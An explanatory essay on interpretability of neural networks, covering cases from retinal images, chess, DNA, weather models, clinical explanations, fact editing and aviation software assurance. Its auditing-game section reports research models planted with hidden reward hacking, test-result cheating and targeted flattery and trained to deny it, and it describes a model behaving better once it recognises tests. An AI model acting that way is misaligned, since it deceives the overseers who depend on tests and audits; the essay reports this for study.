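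*Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) reports that heat maps had not shown which features of the retina mattered for predicting sex. Another group therefore started from measurements that eye specialists already understood, such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports that a simple statistical formula based on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and more oval discs, for example. The formula and the network were tested on different people, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Still, existing knowledge seems to account for much, but not all, of the signal.

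In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to classify sex from photographs of the retina. They studied visualisations of what influenced the network and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. They then tested the hypotheses by measuring those differences directly in photographs, without the network, and nine passed.

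With the usual 5 per cent threshold, testing 14 independent false hypotheses has about an even chance of producing at least one apparent success, so the researchers tested the nine again on new photographs. Five passed. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels, with more branches and branching points, that covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men, which fits the colour difference found earlier.

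The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's. After the training, the ophthalmologists did significantly better.

The second round of measurements shows that the eyes differ, but not that the network uses those differences. The network might have led people to look in the right place while relying on something else. Someone could test this by darkening the area around the disc in a photograph and checking whether the network's answer changes. Generating suitable pictures is now feasible, since eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025).

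### Chess concepts, old and new

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so it must have rediscovered any human ideas it contains. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such ideas with *probes*, which are simple formulas trained to predict a fact, such as whether a player still has both bishops, from a network's activations. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish, a chess program with human-written rules for judging positions, and added 116 of their own.

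Many of the probes worked on the trained network but did poorly on its random starting weights and on the raw description of the board, so training had made the concepts easier to read. Most of the improvement began after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, also compared the openings AlphaZero tried during training with the history of human play and found that the two had developed differently.

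The probes' worst mistakes showed where AlphaZero differed from Stockfish's human-written rules. In the 12 positions where a probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, Black's queen could be captured. The rules counted the queen because it was still on the board, while AlphaZero's activations apparently reflected the coming capture.

A probe can find only the concept it was trained to find, so a low score for familiar concepts doesn't show what a layer encodes instead. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), the early layers of another strong chess network encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, and accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards alien representations. But the deeper layers might instead be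 used to choose a move, which is one of two explanations that McGrath and colleagues considered for the later layers of AlphaZero.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people did not already have. For a given position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with inferior sequences it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's activation space that used as few activations as possible and along which the preferred sequence scored higher at every step. Each direction was a candidate concept, and other positions that fitted it served as examples.

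Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version on a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second kept a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than activations from human games did. It removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so about 17 in every thousand candidates would survive both.

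Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
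| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. That pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice a queen and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without it.

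The grandmasters may have improved because they realised that the answers tended to be strange and began to look for strange moves, rather than because they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it would affect such experienced players less than others. When they trained earlier versions of AlphaZero, they included a comparison group that studied randomly chosen positions. They had no such group for the grandmasters, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

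If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they couldn't name them. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but they admit that it is unclear what its examples have in common. The dermatologists, by contrast, could name what the programs responded to because they already had words for it.

### A blood test and a surprising cue

Biologists have an advantage over chess players, because large databases record what many pieces of proteins do. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou compared these records with the features of a model trained on protein sequences. Many features matched known binding sites or structural patterns. These records make feature labels easier to check, which matters because, as Goodfire points out, people can't read a DNA model's inputs the way they read text.

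Goodfire also looked for something biologists had not expected. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-weight model from the company Prima Mente. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Pleiades processes those fragments, and a second network combines the results to predict whether a person has Alzheimer's disease. The second network was trained on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

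Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation, the chemical tags on DNA, so the researchers expected the model to rely on that. Probes showed that its activations contained information about both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. But probes don't show whether a model uses the information, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features, all closely related to fragment length, accounted for most of the performance.

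They then built a much simpler classifier. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements, and kept the 11 that proved useful most consistently. They did the same with other kinds of measurement and tested the results on 25 people from a separate study:

| Measurements used | AUC | 95 per cent confidence interval |
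|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell that the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The combined classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

Fragment length looks best, but with only 25 people the intervals overlap so much that it might be no better than methylation. The measurements might also reflect how the samples were collected. If the patients' blood had waited longer in the laboratory than other people's, for example, more of its white cells could have broken down and released DNA. Goodfire says its method can't distinguish biology from such artefacts, and that larger studies are under way. For now the result is a promising hypothesis, although on its *Life Sciences* page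 Goodfire calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large general-purpose model of this kind.

It also shows that naming what a model measures can be useful without explaining how the model works. A doctor could calculate the 11 measurements by following a recipe, without using Pleiades. But the recipe does not explain how Pleiades works out the length of a fragment, or how the second network combines millions of fragments into one diagnosis.

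### Storms inside a weather model

Meteorologists can go further, because they know equations that any realistic storm must roughly obey. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied GraphCast, a neural network from DeepMind that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead. Each layer represents the atmosphere with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on a middle layer and compared those features with maps of extreme weather that people had labelled.

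One feature was active in tropical cyclones. They measured the match with a score called F1, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two areas:

F1 = 2 × overlap ÷ (area where the feature signals a storm + area of the storm)

The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, and the best single neuron had 0.01. A feature would score 0.48 if, for example, it marked 100 points, the storm covered 100 points, and 48 points were in both, because F1 would be 96 ÷ 200.

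Two other features rose and fell with the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. The model may have inferred the ice from its effects on the weather. But many things follow the seasons, and MacMillan and Ouellette caution that they have shown only a correlation. They also trained an autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random weights, and its features had daily and yearly rhythms too, so a seasonal rhythm may come from the data alone. However, the random version's features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained model's features followed the weather much more closely.

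The cyclone feature passed a stronger test. The researchers ran GraphCast on Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021, and raised or lowered the feature by 5, 10 or 50 per cent at every step of a ten-day forecast. Raising it made the predicted storm stronger, and lowering it made the storm weaker. The storm kept roughly the same path in every case except the largest increase, which produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

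They then used physics to check the altered storms. Around the centre of a cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

g × slope = v² ÷ r + f × v

Here *v* is the wind speed, *r* is the distance from the centre, *g* is the strength of gravity, and *f* depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. At Ida's latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre needs a slope of about 5.5 metres per kilometre. A wind of 60 metres per second at the same distance needs about 7.8. For moderate changes to the feature, the forecasts stayed close to this balance, which they would not have done if the model had simply added wind without steepening the slope.

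No comparable equation exists for checking whether a language model's answer is reasonable after someone changes a feature. But the balance might not be evidence about the cyclone feature in particular. MacMillan and Ouellette say that GraphCast's later layers may partly correct a disturbed storm, making it plausible again.

The feature is also less clearly a part than its name suggests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, compared GraphCast's features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones. They measured how widely each property is spread across the features with an effective number:

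N = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Each *p* is one feature's share of the total match. If four features have equal shares, N is 4. If one has 70 per cent and three have 10 per cent each, N is about 1.9. In the main dictionary, N was 18.5 for a cyclone's position, 59.5 for its pressure pattern and 703 for its intensity. No single feature stands for "cyclone" the way a kettle's disc detects boiling.

The best feature's response also changed over a storm's life. When Hurricane Dorian was forming in August 2019, the feature was weak and covered only part of the storm. At Dorian's height the feature's F1 score reached 0.85, and as the storm declined the feature matched it poorly again. "Tropical cyclone" would therefore be a slightly wrong label, and "well-organised tropical cyclone" might be better, a distinction it takes a meteorologist to see.

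Liu and colleagues trained five separate dictionaries on the same layer. The best match for position varied from 0.35 to 0.51, and in one dictionary the feature that best tracked position was not the one that best matched the pressure pattern. The general arrangement stayed the same, with several features sharing each property and a smaller group carrying both position and pressure.

The most interesting finding is that deeper layers matched the cyclone's future better than its present. In early layers, the best position feature matched the cyclone's current position and pressure pattern better than those six hours later, and in deeper layers the reverse was true. This is a step from naming features towards explaining the model, because it suggests where a description of the current storm becomes a forecast. It does not show which of the model's operations move the storm. According to *Mechanistic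 Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026), researchers have not yet applied such methods widely to weather models.

### Explanations that mislead experts

The specialists in these studies examined models carefully, often with controls, but people who use explanations in their daily work have less time and fewer safeguards. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two popular explanation tools and surveyed another 197. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much, despite their expertise in building models.

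Doctors can also notice a mistake by comparing an explanation with what they know about the disease. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without help. An ordinary model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with heat maps on the X-rays.

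The researchers also deliberately biased some models, such as one that tended to diagnose heart failure in patients with obesity. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When clinicians also saw heat maps, which pointed to irrelevant parts of the X-ray and should have exposed the bias, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level. The small improvement could have been due to chance.

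A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the reader has to supply the reason. A doctor who already suspects heart failure may take a bright patch near the heart as confirmation, even if the model highlighted it for another reason. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, dermatologists had to say what differed between two pictures before they could connect the difference with the model's output, which leaves less room for this mistake.

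Other research suggests that the problem is common. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* cites earlier evidence that explanations make people rely more on advice even when it is wrong. It also found that doctors who were not radiologists benefited from explained advice when it was correct. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024) adds that experts may not know when to overrule a model whose biases they don't know.

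Some studies measure only whether explanations increase trust. In *PathNarratives* (2023), eight pathologists rated their trust in a program at 3.88 on average, and at 4.63 when it gave more detail. Greater trust is good only if the program is trustworthy, unlike Jabbour and colleagues' biased models.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a newer trial, in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles. A system that gave reasons in the terms dermatologists use raised their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, by 2.8 percentage points compared with a system that gave only a verdict. Eye-tracking showed that they looked more often at parts of the image when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that they were not simply accepting its advice. But the average gain could have come entirely from cases in which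 the system was right, and doctors most need an explanation when it is wrong.

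## Do explanations of a network let people predict it, repair it and vouch for it?

Explanations can mislead clinicians, but it is hard to judge how good an explanation is in a busy hospital. In a cleaner experiment, people predict what a network will do on a new input, with and without an explanation.

### Predicting what a network will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They compared five ways of explaining simple classifiers of text and tables, and found clear evidence of better predictions in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped them.

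Newer experiments use an AI model as the predictor, because it can make thousands of predictions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, began by collecting odd behaviour from real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min".

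Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment of this kind into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. The last two are language models trained to put activations into words. The activation oracle answers questions about the activations, and the natural-language autoencoder describes them freely.

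None of the tools improved the predictions. Across 1,294 claims about Gemma, adding a tool lowered the AUC by 0.005 to 0.012, though every confidence interval included zero. More tool calls, different predictor models and a night of automated tuning made no difference.

The tools usually picked up both what the edit changed and the behaviour it affected, but not the link between them. The free descriptions stated a cause and its effect for only 0.6 per cent of the claims whose edit did change the behaviour. Someone who knows that a kettle contains a disc and a switch, but not that the disc pushes the switch, can't predict what will happen if the disc sticks.

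An important limit of the experiment is that the predictor could not use activation patching, on which much of the work on circuits depends. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change anything, because a predictor that could alter the prompt or the activations would be running the experiment instead of forecasting its result.

Training on the outcomes of thousands of such experiments helped more than the tools did. After this training, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of edits on its own answers about as well as Opus 4.8 did. But a different model trained on the same records did equally well, so there was no sign that Qwen used special access to its own workings. Durand and Lesley's propeller data likewise allowed good predictions without supplying a mechanism.

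Nobody knows the full cause of Gemma's mistakes, so for *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow rules the researchers had chosen. Each model gave yes-or-no answers about descriptions with ten fields, and its rule depended on one to four of those fields. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their answers truthfully, a third to cite irrelevant fields, and a third to give answers alone.

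One AI model saw ten answers, in most versions with some extra information, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second AI model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage it got right:

| Extra information | Models trained to give no explanation | Models trained to explain truthfully | Models trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
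| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how strongly each field affects the answer, much as Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of swapping a neuron's activation. It was the most reliable source of help because it didn't depend on the model's honesty. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2 per cent or less for the sparse-autoencoder methods. Those methods could therefore describe the input without showing which parts of it affected the answer.

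The gain is still only four or five points when the model gives no honest explanation. With rules that used four fields, every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent on the models that gave no explanation, little better than a coin toss. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve the method for about 25 hours, and its 78 variants gained only another one or two points.

### Changing a fact

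To repair a network, people need to know where to intervene. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching to find where a language model stores a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They then changed weights in the layers they had identified, and the model's output placed the tower in Rome.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps with editing it. They tried editing facts at different layers of the model GPT-J. The choice of layer greatly affected whether an edit succeeded, but the best layer to edit was almost unrelated to where patching had located the particular fact.

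Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer had no part in the original answer. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream. Suppose layer 6 adds 2 to the score for "Paris" and layer 10 adds nothing. If an editor then makes layer 10 add 3 to the score for "Rome", the model will answer "Rome". Similarly, someone can cool an overheated room by turning down the radiator, even if the real fault is a thermostat that reads too low.

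In this example, layer 6 still supplies "Paris". If the model is then asked which language people speak around the tower, layer 8 may use "Paris" before the edit at layer 10 takes effect, and the model may answer "French". An edit that changes one answer therefore may not repair the fault.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied repair in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They compared edits to the components that most affected the final answer with edits to the earlier components that seem to look the fact up. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question was asked in another form and when someone tried to retrain the old fact, and they did less damage elsewhere. Knowing the mechanism helped with repair here, but the size of a component's effect on the output was by itself a poor guide to which components to edit.

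### Finding a fault that someone planted

Someone who edits a model to give a different location for the Eiffel Tower knows in advance what to change. Repairers more often begin with a device that misbehaves for unknown reasons, or one that may have no fault. To practise on this problem, researchers play *auditing games*, in which one team plants a fault in a model and others try to find it.

In the best-known auditing game, which Anthropic ran in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, including by exploiting those programs' known mistakes, and not to admit this. Three of the four investigating teams found the hidden aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. Some of the successful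 teams used sparse autoencoders productively, but it's unclear how much these added, because the teams could also have found the aim by searching the training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test that compares the tools. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using several training methods, and trained the models to resist confessing. One version gave Anthropic's researchers only praise but treated everyone else normally. Another favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

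The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best addition was a second AI model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised success to 58.0 per cent without examining the target's internals.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less. Five of them raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession. On models with the tougher training, they made the investigator slightly less successful. A tool meant to make the target more honest reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

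Sometimes a tool helped the investigator. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by conversation and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which had shown features for AI governance and criticism of government. But with two of the tools that only prompted the model, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues say that this gap between having evidence and using it may narrow as investigators become more capable.

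Tests on planted faults may also overstate how well the tools work. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that activation oracles matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of three tests in which a model was keeping a secret. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the same kind of tool on natural behaviour. They suggest that a secret word learned in training may show up in a model's activations although nobody has mentioned it, so an investigator can simply look for whatever is out of place. By contrast, Gemma's mistake about randomNum came from two words that were already in the prompt.

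A repairer seems to need more help choosing between possible causes of a network's strange behaviour than proposing them, though internal tools might still suggest causes that nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to explain such behaviour. In one, a model kept giving a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicted, because it had memorised a mislabelled problem. The team described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older AI models that could not have read about the cases. The older models' first three guesses included the cause at least six times out of ten in every case.

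### Google DeepMind changes course

Results like these have changed some researchers' goals. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could help with the practical task of detecting users who want help to cause harm. They expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar tricks, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

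Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on new kinds of disguised request. A single dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the dictionary had lost relevant information.

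The features did expose a flaw in the data. Harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team corrected this before making the comparison. The features were useful here, though Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on problems of this kind with simpler methods.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced a wider change, saying it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The reasons included persistent errors in feature dictionaries, self-repair, and the growing complexity of models that reason at length and use tools. The team now picks a concrete task with a measurable result, tries the simplest method first, and judges explanations by whether they improve the result.

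*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for simple methods, and its leading example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests fell unexpectedly to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved accordingly. To suppress this recognition, researchers found the direction in activation space that separated a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had little idea how the model recognised a test, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the single pair of prompts. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, however, so some of the 8 per cent may come from the intervention itself.

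One critic of the change of strategy, commenting on the announcement, objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that researchers who insist on useful results within ten years may never look for deep explanations. The team had accepted that complete reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, and described it as one bet among several.

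Earlier in 2025, Amodei had argued for a much more ambitious goal, something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, guide attempts to correct it, and then show whether they had worked. Amodei would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. As evidence, Amodei cited recent progress, including the tracing of circuits, the success of several teams in the auditing game, and the discovery of more than 30 million features in one commercial model. Amodei also guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

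The 2026 benchmarks are evidence against the nearer date. On AuditBench, the best way to find a fault was to ask better questions, and the internal tools helped least on the models that were hardest to audit. The benchmarks don't refute the longer forecast, because they tested only particular tools used by particular AI investigators. Amodei and the DeepMind team agree that partial understanding is useful, but disagree about how complete it is likely to become. That completeness matters more for a safety claim than for a repair.

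### Vouching for a system

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which American and European authorities both accept. It grades software by how much harm a failure could do. In the more demanding grades, developers must trace every piece of source code to a requirement, and every requirement to code and tests. They must also account for or remove any line of code that the tests never run.

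Traceability helps reviewers rule out unwanted code. If a programmer had secretly added code that treats one airline's aircraft differently, a reviewer who followed the rule would find no requirement for it and ask why it was there.

A network's weights cannot meet this standard, although the code that multiplies them can. Training sets each weight through a huge number of small corrections for different examples, and the same weight then contributes to many unrelated answers. A reviewer will find no requirement that explains why a weight is 0.0173 rather than 0.0174. Looking for unused code doesn't help either, because almost any input to an ordinary network runs nearly all the arithmetic.

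Developers might hope to make up for this with testing. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of uses and that trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below one in 1,000, testers need enough clean trials that a system failing once in 1,000 uses would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

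0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would still have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without one. If one failure occurs, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim. Retraining the network to fix the failure changes its weights, so strictly they should then start counting again.

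The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. For large airliners, authorities expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. It is one reason aviation relies so heavily on how developers design and check software, as well as on how it performs.

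The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. That assumption fails when a model behaves differently in tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did, or when people search for a way past its safeguards. Even random sampling can miss a rare trigger. If one user in 10,000 mentions being a researcher at Anthropic, there is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 random conversations include no such user, and the model that praises only those researchers would then look normal.

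A good explanation could greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose it showed that a certain failure can occur only when users name their employer, which happens in one conversation in 1,000. Testers could run 3,000 such conversations. If none failed, they could claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 for these conversations, and so below one in a million overall. Random testing would need about three million conversations to support the same claim.

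The weak point is the word "only", because justifying it means showing that nothing else in the network can cause the failure. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, is more optimistic about using internal tools to show that a model has a fault than to show that it has none. Finding a circuit that produces deception would be good evidence of a problem, but researchers who found none might just have missed it. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent to be sure. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Nanda in July 2025, wrote that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should still be useful if other techniques fill the gaps. That would be a good extra check, but it could easily miss rare failures.

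The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes judging an explanation's accuracy and completeness separately, according to the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026). This makes it possible to distinguish what repair requires from what vouching requires. An accurate but incomplete explanation of a kettle may be enough to mend it, but someone who vouches for the kettle also needs to know that no other part can keep the element switched on.

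Aviation authorities have begun to set out what they would accept in place of traceable code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls its approach "learning assurance" in guidance published in 2024. Developers must define the conditions in which a model will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They must also keep the test data separate from the training data and show that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. The agency also asks for explanations suited to the system's users. Where developers can't explain enough, they have to limit the remaining risk in other ways. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience.

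Engineers can also put a conventional program in charge of the learned one. If an aircraft steered by a network approaches a limit on speed or height, the conventional program takes over and flies a simple, safe path. Developers can trace every line of the conventional program, so the safety claim no longer depends on explaining the network. The second cut-out in a kettle works on the same principle. But this arrangement needs a limit that a simple program can check, such as one on speed or height. Nobody has written a comparable check for whether a language model's advice is honest.

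## Can models be built so that experts can take them apart?

A kettle is easy to repair partly because its maker chose to build it from separate parts. People who train models can similarly fix some of a model's structure before training, which leaves less to discover afterwards. They may fix the form of the whole model or just a single equation inside it, but either choice lowers accuracy or requires more labour or computing power.

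### Models small enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people often use *black boxes*, models too complicated for anyone to follow, when they don't need them. Rudin came to this view through a project for the New York electricity company Con Edison, which wanted to predict manhole fires and explosions. The data included dispatchers' hastily typed notes and cable records from the 1880s. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin recalls that a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could read them and point out mistakes in the data, and the predictions became more accurate than those of any of the black boxes.

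Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, as a short decision tree or a scorecard that adds up points does. The designer fixes the model's form in advance, and training determines the questions and the points.

The argument that such models can be accurate relies on the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. It contains every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it by a limit on error:

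error of the model ≤ error of the best model + θ

θ is the extra error someone is willing to accept. If the best model misjudges 200 of 1,000 loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misjudges 210 or fewer.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large Rashomon set probably includes a simple model. All possible models can be pictured as points on a map, with similar models close together. If every point is within a kilometre of a simple model, then a Rashomon set with room for a circle of one-kilometre radius must contain a simple model. A set with room for four such circles that don't overlap must contain at least four simple models.

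The set tends to be large when the outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one loses a job, which no model can learn from the records. A complicated model that fits such accidents does worse on new borrowers, so it loses its advantage over simpler ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests trying several very different learning methods as a quick check. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large. Finding the best small model can still be computationally hard, but Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says current programs can find accurate small decision trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

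This reasoning applies best to tables of records about loans, patients or crimes. Rudin accepts that pictures and language are different, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. She also accepts that enormously complex networks dominate both fields. Nobody has shown that a model that writes or translates well could fit on an index card, and Lillicrap and Kording's argument that such a model needs many separate facts is a reason to doubt that it could.

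A readable model also doesn't show why the outcomes it predicts happen. A bank's model may rely heavily on a borrower's age while an equally accurate model ignores age, so the bank learns how its model makes predictions but not why people default.

### Models that use an expert's concepts

An X-ray is too complicated for a scorecard, but a network can turn it into a few ratings that a scorecard could use. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) graded knee arthritis this way. The first stage of their model rates ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second stage works out the severity from these ratings alone. People choose the ten signs in advance, and the model learns during training how to recognise and combine them.

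Suppose the second stage used this formula, with invented numbers, to grade severity from 0 to 3:

severity = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs

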